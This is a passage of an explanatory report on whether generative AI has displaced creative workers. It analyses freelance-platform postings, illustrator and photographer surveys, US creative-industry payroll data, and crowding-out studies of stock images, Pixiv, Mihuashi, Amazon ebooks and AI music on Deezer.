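Some categories lost a large part of their initial share of postings, even though the changes are small in percentage points. Content writing fell from about 1.84% of the website's postings to 1.27% in one year, losing nearly a third of its share. Art and illustration lost about a ninth. Graphic design fell by the same 0.14 points as illustration, but from a far larger base, so its proportional loss was small.

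Content writing did even worse over a longer period. Its postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Chin and colleagues also say that its share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was roughly three times its share of Upwork postings two years earlier, which puts the earlier share near 5%. If so, content writing lost around three-quarters of its share of the marketplace in three years.

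By contrast, video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. Clients may still want someone to edit the footage and deliver a finished film. This growth may not last, because much of the period covered came before Veo 3 and Sora 2, and AI-made video has improved since.

Chin and colleagues tested whether these shifts follow ChatGPT use more generally. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023, and called the result AI intensity. If people are using ChatGPT instead of hiring, categories with high intensity should lose share and those with low intensity should gain it. Of 63 categories, 43 fit that pattern, 14 lost share despite low intensity, and six gained share despite high intensity.

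About half the categories would fit by chance, so the 43 that do fit show a real but loose pattern. The method may hide part of that pattern because it uses the early 2023 share to calculate both intensity and later growth. A category with unusually many postings that spring would appear to have low intensity and then lose share, which would count as evidence against substitution even if AI had nothing to do with the decline.

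### What shares leave out

Growth in web and mobile development could lower writing's share of job postings even if no writer lost work. But the number of content writing postings also fell, so the drop in its share wasn't due only to growth elsewhere. For illustration, Chin and colleagues report only the share, not the number of postings.

Content writing fell at more than twice the overall rate, so the marketplace as a whole must also have been shrinking. Chin and colleagues do not say by how much. If total postings fell by 30%, content-writing postings would have fallen by more than 60%, and a category that kept the same share would have lost 30%. Even video, which gained share by growing by a third relative to the rest, would have had about 7% fewer postings than before.

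AI may not have caused the overall decline. Clients may have had less money or moved to other websites. But a shrinking marketplace is consistent with Stevens's finding, from Ramp's payment records, that firms cut their spending on freelance platforms while buying more AI.

The ChatGPT data also has gaps. It counts a conversation about a poem for a friend's birthday as content writing, although few people would have paid someone to write one. The sample covers only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it leaves out business accounts and any use of Midjourney. Chin and colleagues state that their comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

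Some of the lost work may have come back in another form. Clients now post jobs that ask for AI skills or for someone to improve AI output. These projects are bigger but pay about the same per hour. Their fixed budgets are about 52% higher than those of other jobs in the same category and month, and freelancers on hourly contracts work 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher. Between 2023 and 2025, video production's share of these jobs grew and AI-generated writing's share shrank, so a displaced blog writer could not simply switch to producing blog posts with AI.

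### What illustrators report

In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a UK professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. According to a summary in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Corrêa de Brito (2026) notes in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists were among those who had lost work.

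More than half of the illustrators said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year. The association's report warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

The rise from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026 does not show that clients are dropping illustrators faster than before. The question seems to be whether a person has ever lost work to AI. Anyone who truthfully answered yes in 2025 would have to answer yes again in 2026, so the figure would rise each year even if losses continued at a steady rate. If the two surveys had reached the same people, about a fifth of those who had not lost work by 2025 would have lost some by the following autumn.

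The 2025 and 2026 surveys probably did not reach the same people. In 2026, 60% of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, so about four in ten respondents must have belonged to the first group. If that group made up a smaller share of respondents in 2025, the change in who answered explains some of the increase.

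### Who answers these surveys

The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was likely to attract people who had already lost work to AI. The association opened the invitation by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation, and explained that it wanted evidence to present to decision-makers. Illustrators with plenty of commissions and no interest in AI had little reason to go on to the survey.

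A survey can greatly overstate losses if people who have lost work are more likely to answer it. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 illustrators, 2,000 have lost work to AI. If 12% of those 2,000 answer and only 3.5% of the rest do, the survey gets 240 people who have lost work and 280 who haven't. About 46% of respondents would have lost work, compared with 20% of the whole group.

A survey of photographers shows how uncertain estimates of lost work can be. The UK's Association of Photographers heard from about 600 of its estimated 3,000 members, and 58% of those who responded had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody who didn't respond had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

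The same photographers reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year. Photographers can evidently lose jobs to AI and still earn more overall, perhaps because their remaining jobs pay better or because they found other clients. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers. These figures presumably exclude people who had given up illustration.

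Surveys of authors have similar problems. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a UK trade union, surveyed its 12,500 members and some other authors. It received 787 replies, so at most about 6% of members responded (downthetubes, *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*, 2024). Among those who replied, a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI (The Bookseller, *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*).

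In the latest large survey of novelists, from the University of Cambridge, 39% said AI had already cut their income and 85% expected it to do so in future. Most of the copywriters who lost work writing "About Us" pages don't sell books under their own names as novelists do, and no survey of authors covers them well, so the platform data are better evidence for them.

The organisations' surveys are also not independent of one another. The Society of Authors and the associations of illustrators and photographers all belong to the coalition that published *Brave New World?*, according to Creative Boom, and are campaigning for the same regulation. Their members' answers may still be accurate, but similar percentages from these surveys should not count as separate confirmations.

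In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, seven of the 11 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed in design and media said AI was replacing work, compared with four of the nine in marketing and writing. On freelance platforms, by contrast, writers seem to have lost more work than people who make images. The interviews covered so few people that two or three different answers would have reversed the order of the two groups.

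### Commissions that never reach a platform

Despite their faults, the surveys cover a part of the market that the platform studies miss. A children's publisher usually finds an illustrator through an agent or a previous book, and a magazine's art director phones someone whose work they know. These jobs aren't posted on Upwork. If the art director generates the picture instead, the illustrator may notice only that the calls have stopped, though sometimes the client explains why.

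The sums also differ greatly. Freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample averaged about $200 a month from Upwork, so even a 14% loss would be only $28 a month. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, people who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it reported far larger losses. According to 新京报, over half of them had lost at least £2,500 in the past year, four in ten at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more. Even if each person lost only the minimum for their bracket, the average would be about £3,400. This average can't be applied to every illustrator who answered yes, because people with large, definite losses are the most likely to be able to name a sum.

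A large share of illustrators can lose work while the profession as a whole loses little. If 46 out of 100 illustrators with 20 commissions a year each lose two to AI, the group loses 92 of its 2,000 commissions, or 4.6%. If they lose ten each, the group loses 23%. The survey result would be 46% in both cases. Asking each illustrator how many commissions they had in 2022 and how many they have now would measure the loss much better.

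## Has AI reduced employment in the creative industries?

American film, publishing and broadcasting companies employ far fewer people than they did in 2022. AI probably caused some of the fall, but older and simpler causes explain most of it. Payroll figures leave out the freelancers whose lost work shows up in data from freelance platforms, but they cover whole industries and go back decades, so they can show which losses began before AI tools were useful.

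Politano, who writes about economic data, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost over 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there is no general recession now.

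### Checking the count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly estimates from a survey of employers. These are the changes over the year to October 2026:

| Industry | Jobs | Change in a year | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 328,400 | −19,600 | −5.6% |
| Broadcasting and streaming | 327,600 | −15,200 | −4.4% |
| Publishing, including software | 880,000 | −23,500 | −2.6% |
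| Advertising and public relations | 478,200 | −2,900 | −0.6% |
| Specialised design | 151,300 | +4,000 | +2.7% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 592,900 | −12,100 | −2.0% |
| Museums and historical sites | 184,400 | +3,400 | +1.9% |
| Telecommunications, for comparison | 559,100 | −35,000 | −5.9% |

The first three industries together lost 58,300 jobs, close to Politano's figure for the last year, although publishing here includes software companies. Telecommunications lost a larger share of its jobs than any of the three, so a fall of about 5% is not unique to creative work.

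Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital field is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. The latest year doesn't fit that pattern well, since design gained jobs while performing arts and sports lost them. But both categories mix different kinds of work. Design includes interior designers as well as graphic designers, and the performing arts category includes sports teams, agents and independent artists and writers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports that in Politano's data performing arts and museums grew, while employment with independent artists fell sharply. The broader category may therefore hide a real contrast between live and digital work.

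Revisions can also change recent figures a lot. In December 2025, *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, put film and sound employment for October 2025 at 390,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since cut that estimate to 348,000. Comparing the old figure with October 2026 would show a loss of 61,600 jobs, about three times the 19,600 calculated from the revised figure.

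The unemployment rate is even less reliable, because it comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers. Among film and sound workers, it rose from 10.7% to 19.3% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, yet the industry's payrolls grew by 3,200 that month.

### When the film jobs disappeared

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) shows that employment in film and video production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and fell to 233,400 by January 2023. Those three months account for more than half of the 103,900 jobs lost between the peak and February 2026. AI can't have caused this early drop, because ChatGPT came out midway through those months and no AI tool could yet make usable film footage. Most of the early drop came in a single month, which suggests that part of it may be a statistical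 artefact.

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July. Film production employment fell to 206,000 in August, recovered to 232,800 by February 2024, and fell again to 200,600 in December 2024, when OpenAI released Sora widely. By then film production had lost 88,500 jobs, or 85% of its total loss to February 2026.

FRED's *Employment for Information*, an annual series that includes self-employed people, shows the same timing. Film and sound recording lost 31,800 jobs in 2023, 40,600 in 2024 and only 6,900 in 2025. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have grown in 2025, when Veo 3 and Sora 2 made AI video much better. AI is a more plausible cause of the further fall in the payroll figures since October 2025.

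The 2022 peak was also unusually high. Film production employed 244,800 people in February 2020, just before the pandemic, so about 44,000 of the jobs lost since 2022 were added in the boom that followed. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report on California's creative economy, describes how streaming services raced to make new programmes until costs exceeded their subscription income, then cut their budgets and produced far less. That explains why employment fell from its peak, but not why it fell to about 60,000 below its pre-pandemic level.

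If studios made fewer programmes, output should have fallen along with employment, whereas it should have held up if AI did the work instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the industry's output rose by 3.7% in 2023 and fell by 1.4% in 2024, while its use of labour fell by 14.8% and then 6.5%. Most of this gap opened during the strikes, when studios could keep earning from films they had already made while paying almost nobody to make new ones, so it is not necessarily a sign of automation.

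### What the other explanations predict

| Explanation | Prediction | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | Production jobs fall from a peak in about 2022 while cinema jobs hold steady | Yes, but production fell further than a return to normal |
| Strikes | Jobs plunge in mid-2023, then recover | Partly; the recovery was incomplete and brief |
| Production moving abroad | Crews lose work in the US and gain it elsewhere | The American half holds; US figures can't test the rest |
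| Studio mergers | Duplicated office jobs go first, soon after each deal | Industry totals can't show this |
| Decline of print | Jobs fall at the same rate as before 2022 | Yes |
| Social media creators | Traditional broadcasters lose jobs fastest | Yes, in the latest year |
| AI | Losses grow as tools improve, and the most exposed occupations do worst | Mostly not, except among young workers |

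Print publishing is the clearest case of a decline that began before generative AI, as publishers had been cutting jobs every year since 2000. Newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers had 833,000 jobs in 2000, 400,800 in 2016 and 269,700 in 2022, according to FRED. If jobs had kept falling at the 2016 to 2019 rate, about 222,000 would have remained in 2025. The actual number was 229,500. AI might still have eliminated some print jobs if the decline would otherwise have slowed.

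Print lost about 40,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025, also far fewer than the 70,000 Politano counts for publishing. Politano's count runs into 2026 and may include other kinds of publisher.

Radio and television stations lost about 7% of their non-supervisory jobs between November 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while streaming services and social networks lost about 4%. Viewers' move to social media could explain the difference. Many people who make videos for social media are self-employed, so payroll employment can fall even while more people earn money from video.

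Otis College concludes that AI is not responsible for the loss of 114,000 creative jobs in California since late 2022. It first compares California with the country as a whole and finds that about half the loss matches the national decline in the same industries. The other 57,000 job losses are specific to California, and the college attributes them to the state's high costs because the industries most exposed to AI did not fall furthest behind the rest of the country.

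This argument doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because any creative jobs AI destroyed across the country would be counted in the half of the losses that matches national trends. The sector losses are also too small to add up to the California half. The four sectors with the largest state-specific losses lost 17,100 jobs between them, and the other five can't have lost more than 4,000 each, so the total is at most 37,100.

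Its second argument is better. Writers, artists and software developers, whose tasks AI can do most easily, have gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers have lost them. An end to the streaming boom would produce this pattern, which is the opposite of what exposure scores would suggest. But AI has replaced actors in Chinese micro dramas faster than almost any other workers, even though exposure scores rate actors as fairly safe, so the scores may be a poor guide to which creative workers AI threatens.

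High AI adoption in industries that are losing jobs doesn't prove that AI caused the losses. Otis College cites a Census Bureau survey in which 43% of film and sound companies and 46% of publishers had recently used AI, compared with about 20% of all American businesses. But several of the production studios that Otis College's researchers interviewed used it mainly for tasks such as email and billing.

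### Comparing artists with other artists

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare artistic occupations with high and low AI exposure from 2017 to 2024. It draws on exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, an employer survey of jobs and wages, and a large household survey that includes self-employed people.

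AI exposure scores vary widely across creative occupations. Dancers score about 0.04 and actors 0.18, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*. On a similar scale, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives poets, lyricists and creative writers 0.839, the highest score of any occupation.

Makridis found little evidence that artists more exposed to AI lost earnings through 2023, with estimates close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. However, some versions of the analysis show weaker employment growth in 2023 for the more exposed occupations. Working hours changed more clearly than pay, perhaps because AI gave artists more drafts and revisions to work through. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis calls the results "somewhat positive" and stresses that the standard errors were high.

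The comparison could easily miss harm. Its less exposed group includes actors, whose work collapsed during the 2023 strikes. If writers lost work to AI while actors lost it to strikes, the two groups would look alike. The employer survey also pools three years of responses, so a sudden fall in 2023 would appear only gradually. And the data end before AI video was good enough to replace much filming.

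Average earnings can also rise because low-paid workers leave. Suppose five illustrators earn $60,000 and five earn $30,000, an average of $45,000. If two of the lower-paid illustrators lose their work to AI and leave, the average rises to $48,750, although the group's total earnings have fallen by 13%.

Artists themselves describe a much worse situation. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects at work, including fewer job opportunities. As with the illustrators' surveys, people harmed by AI are more likely to respond. But artists can notice that they are losing clients long before the losses show up in national statistics.

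Studies of the whole economy have also mostly found no clear effect on total employment, but their margins of error are wide. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations with similar workforces whose exposure to AI grew by different amounts. Employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 1.9% relative to the others, with a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 4.6% loss to a 1% gain.

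*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) considers an extreme scenario in which employers converted all the working hours involving AI into job cuts. Neither of its two main employment estimates can rule out that scenario if those hours rise in proportion to AI exposure.

### Missing jobs for beginners

A company that wants fewer staff can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so young workers may be the first to suffer. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, losses among workers under 30 could account for roughly the whole fall in employment in exposed occupations. These workers hold about a quarter of the jobs in those occupations, which implies that their employment fell by roughly 7%. Graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations gained full-time jobs and hours. Part of the gap between young people's employment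 in exposed and less exposed occupations arose because their jobs in healthcare and other in-person services held up unusually well.

Payroll records covering millions of Americans show a bigger gap among the youngest workers. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

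Young workers' job prospects also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries with older colleagues and with both age groups in other industries. The young workers in exposed industries gained or lost at least 5% relative to these groups in every period studied, including the 2001 recession and its aftermath. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists overhiring during the pandemic, alongside automation, as a reason for job losses since late 2022 in white-collar sectors, including the information sector, which covers film, publishing and broadcasting.

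None of these figures separates out creative jobs, and the evidence on those jobs is mostly anecdotal. One video editor told Otis College's researchers, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and said that people kept recommending AI tools instead. Assistants learn the trade by sitting beside experienced editors, so cutting assistant jobs could lead to a shortage of skilled editors later. Still, Otis College concludes that entry-level creative jobs are not yet disappearing on a large scale.

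By contrast, Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months. However, Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals, and six months is too short to show much about a four-year decline. Total creative postings could also have risen while junior ones fell.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Nobody has directly measured AI's share of the job losses. Of Politano's 200,000 lost jobs, 70,000 were in publishing, where print shrank no faster than before, and 44,000 were film jobs that existed only during the boom. Excluding both groups leaves 86,000, or about two-fifths of the total, as a rough upper limit on the losses due to AI. The true figure would be that high only if strikes, mergers and production moving abroad caused none of the remaining losses.

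The limit depends heavily on when AI could first replace film workers. If it replaced none before Sora's wide release in December 2024, the 88,500 film job losses up to then all had other causes, and the limit drops to about 40,000, or a fifth. That date may be too late, since studios could already use AI for concept art, scripts and voices before then.

The economy-wide estimate gives a similar range. Film, publishing and broadcasting had about 1.6 million jobs in October 2025, so a loss of 1.9% would be about 30,000 jobs (15% of Politano's total) and a loss of 4.6% would be about 74,000 (37%). Creative jobs may be hit harder than the average exposed job, but these industries also employ many people whose work AI can't do.

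AI's share of the payroll losses is therefore probably under a fifth and could be close to zero, though two-fifths is not impossible. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* recommends narrowing that range by publishing the hours of AI use in each occupation alongside employment figures.

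## What happens to human creators when cheap AI work floods a market?

Many creators have neither an employer nor a client. They upload pictures, books or songs to a website and earn money only if somebody chooses their work, so AI can cost them income without anyone deciding to replace them. Crowding out occurs when human creators produce less, or leave a market, because AI work takes their sales or audience. The evidence of crowding out is good for stock photographers and anime illustrators but mixed for authors. AI songs have attracted few genuine listeners so far.

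### Why more choice can leave each work with fewer buyers

Suppose a website sells 100 photographs of lighthouses, and each buyer looks at 20 of them at random. On average, a fifth of buyers see each photograph. If AI users add another 100 pictures, only a tenth of buyers see each one, so the photographers lose half their audience unless the larger selection attracts more buyers.

Buyers could end up better or worse off. Somebody who needs a picture of a lighthouse in a snowstorm may find one. But if the AI pictures are useless, a buyer who looks at 20 pictures now sees only about ten worth considering and may give up, a problem known as congestion. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) presents a model in which the outcome depends on how much cheaper AI production is and how much buyers like the results. If AI pictures are very cheap and poor, buyers leave and the market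 shrinks. If they are good, sales grow, but the number of pictures can grow even faster, which makes each one less likely to sell.

A flood of weaker work can still give readers better books to choose from. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) gives an example in which the number of new books rises from 200,000 to a million, while average quality falls by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely quality varies). On those assumptions, the 20,000th-best book improves from 1.28 standard deviations above the old average to 1.55, because there are five times as many attempts. The 200th-best barely changes, from 3.09 to 3.04. The gain would therefore go to people who read dozens of books in one genre, rather than to those who read only the very best.

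### A stock image site that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock image sites, where buyers pay a monthly subscription and every picture costs the same. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them, and the change took effect six months later. For legal reasons, it did not allow AI-generated pictures of brands such as Starbucks and Chanel. The researchers therefore used 395 brand search terms as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study of 1,841 terms.

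According to the paper's introduction, the number of new pictures rose by 78% and sales by 39%, while about 23% of the people selling human-made pictures left. Sales per new picture therefore fell by about a fifth (1.39 / 1.78 ≈ 0.78).

The 78% and 39% are too low, however. The study measured changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when the changes are small. Its estimate of 0.786 for new pictures means an increase of 119% (e^0.786 = 2.19), which is the figure in the paper's own results section. Converting the other estimates in the same way gives:

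| Monthly change where the site allowed AI | All pictures | Human-made pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | −20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |

By these figures, sales per picture fell by about a third (1.48 ÷ 2.19 ≈ 0.68). Goldberg and Lam also estimated directly that the share of new pictures that sold in these markets fell by 4.8 percentage points from 24%, a drop of a fifth. The true fall is probably between a fifth and a third.

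The people who kept selling human-made pictures also did worse. Total sales of these pictures fell by 32% while the number of sellers fell by 22%, so sales per remaining seller dropped by about 12%. Not everyone who left the count gave up, since a photographer who switched entirely to AI would also drop out of it. Uploads of human-made pictures had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of AI pictures, so some sellers were reacting to what they expected, or protesting, rather than responding to lost sales.

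The study also reports a rise in quality, measured by predicted sales. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pictures from before the change to predict from their content whether they would sell. Given one picture that had sold and one that had not, it would score the sold one higher about 72% of the time. A higher score means that a picture resembles those that used to sell, which is weak evidence of artistic merit. The introduction puts the rise at about 2%, but the detailed results show 0.45 points on an average of 49.4, or just under 1%. Human-made pictures improved slightly too, probably because weaker sellers left.

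The market changed most in niche subjects, where AI pictures took over almost completely, though sales also grew fastest there. Uploads of human-made pictures fell by about 17% for pictures of people, compared with 23% for other subjects. The site requires signed permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, which a photographer can get from a model more easily than an AI user can get from a stranger who resembles a generated face.

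Goldberg and Lam could tell from their sales data whether a picture had ever sold, but not how many times. They argue that most pictures sell only once, because buyers want ones that nobody else has used. If that is wrong, buyers may have chosen some of the new pictures in place of old ones, in which case the market grew by less than 48%.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a website where people share drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Most do it as a hobby, but some use the site to find paying subscribers or commissions. On 3 October 2022 the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. The generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one picture to the next, as a comic requires.

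*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. From October 2022 to March 2023, illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than if they had kept pace with the comic artists.

Uploads by commercial illustrators, who usually linked their posts to a page where people could pay for their work, fell by 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists. But commercial comic artists' uploads grew by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists, and commercial illustrators kept up their output about 6% better than hobbyist illustrators did. The 14.3% is a loss only if commercial illustrators would otherwise have shared in the commercial comic artists' growth.

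The evidence on attention is stronger. Pixiv records when users bookmark pictures they want to keep. After the launch, each illustration received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. Newcomers who mainly posted AI pictures uploaded about 15 a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator, so viewers had far more to look through. Bookmarks fell most for franchises with the most AI pictures. Uploads seemed to follow the same pattern, but that link was weak enough to be due to chance.

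Some illustrators moved away from subjects popular with AI users. Among the 15% whose usual tags (labels such as "black hair") attracted the most AI pictures, the share of tags that were AI-heavy fell from about 20% to 18%. Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures also began to draw characters from more franchises, such as adding Naruto to Pokémon. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging. But illustrators who happened to use certain tags heavily in the past tend to drift back towards the average anyway, and the less exposed illustrators did start using the AI-heavy tags slightly more. An illustrator can also drop a tag without changing the drawing.

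The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. The least prolific half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped beginners with sketches. Studies that follow only successful artists may therefore overstate the average fall in output.

These results cover only six months, and the tools have changed since. Newer image generators can keep a character consistent from one image to the next, so comic artists have probably lost much of their protection from AI competition.

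### The same generator on a Chinese commissioning site

Three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers leaked it, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. It spread quickly in China, where artists had had little access to foreign generators. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied the leak's effect on Mihuashi, a site where clients describe the picture they want, post a price range and choose an artist. They compared orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which suited the leaked model, with orders for wallpapers, which did not.

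They report that the average price fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures contradict each other, because 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders would be only 80% of the old revenue. As in the stock image study, the percentages are unconverted logarithms. Converting them removes the contradiction:

| | As reported | Converted | Completed orders only, converted |
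|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | −39% |
| Orders | +121% | +235% | +223% |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | +97% |

Prices roughly halved, orders more than tripled and artists' total revenue grew. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders.

This looks like the opposite of what happened on Pixiv, even though the AI model was the same, probably mainly because the two sites sell different things. On Pixiv and the stock image site, AI pictures sit beside human ones and compete for the same viewers. A client on Mihuashi hires an artist to draw a particular character and revise it until it is right. The 2022 model was bad at small revisions, so clients still needed artists, who could use AI to work faster and charge less. In the report's terms, this was mostly augmentation. Lower prices then attracted people who wanted a picture for personal use and had never been able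 to afford one. Prices for commercial orders fell by only about 9%.

Higher total revenue doesn't necessarily make artists better off. An artist who earns 47% less per order must finish each one in about half the time to keep the same hourly pay. The study has no data on the hours artists worked or on which artists used AI. Some of the fall in price comes from a shift towards simpler personal orders.

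The estimates are shaky. Zhang and colleagues measured the bottom of each client's price range, not the final payment. Each group contained only one kind of picture, so they can't separate the leak's effect from anything else that affected character drawings that winter, such as a popular new game. Their estimate for personal orders converts to a 19-fold increase in under five months, which suggests that orders started very low or that something else changed on the site. Later models are also much better at revisions, so clients now need artists less for that work.

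### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through Pangram's AI detector and found AI text in more than half of the 2025 releases.

Most of these AI books attracted few readers. After adjusting for category and release date, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written ones. Much of this gap arose because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, only about a third of the gap remained.

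Much as in the earlier illustration, the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were. The researchers estimated that AI books increased consumer surplus, the difference between what readers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. This estimate assumes that nobody who used AI would have written a book without it, so the true gain is probably smaller. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), a later version of the paper, describes the gain only as modest.

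Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out established authors. People who had published before 2023 released more books afterwards, and the number they produced without AI stayed stable.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, are more pessimistic. They checked the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, for AI-generated text and matched the novels to Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles and 12% of sales. A few were very successful, and the top one earned $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

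In their sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This implies that revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it started almost empty. Even a steady rate of publication would have made the catalogue 13 times larger by early 2026. If novels earn most of their money soon after launch, revenue per book would have fallen even without AI, as older titles came to make up more of the catalogue.

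A fairer comparison counts each book's sales only up to 90 days after release. On that measure, human-written books released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI had spread least and revenue per book rose by 35%. These results fit the idea that AI books reduce human authors' earnings, but the study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which genres readers like.

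The two studies can both be right. Reimers and Waldfogel counted the books that established authors released, and an author can keep publishing while earning less from each book. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at genre fiction, where many readers pay for Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that pays authors from a shared pool. Human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited. Courts may use this kind of evidence when they decide whether AI companies can train on copyrighted books without permission.

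Both studies depend on AI detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that the detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Pangram missed nearly all of the passages by fine-tuned models in the MFA writers' contest, so the studies may have counted the most convincing AI novels as human.

### Half the uploads and little of the listening

AI tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

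Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone had used software to play the tracks, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, close to the under 0.5% that Barmack gives for Apple Music.

Fake streams can take money from musicians even if nobody hears the songs, because streaming services usually pay royalties from a shared pool, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Suppose a service divides £1 million among 100 million genuine streams, so each earns 1p. If a fraudster adds five million fake streams, each stream earns about 0.95p, and real musicians lose roughly £48,000. AI makes this easier because a fraudster can generate thousands of songs and spread the fake streams across them, so that none becomes suspiciously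 popular. Deezer says the effect on artists' royalties is minimal because it excludes the fraud it detects from the pool, but this doesn't cover fraud it misses or fraud on other services.

Deezer's listening figure for AI tracks is low partly because the company leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer gives this as the reason in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The company also sells its detection software to other music businesses, so it benefits when they worry about AI.

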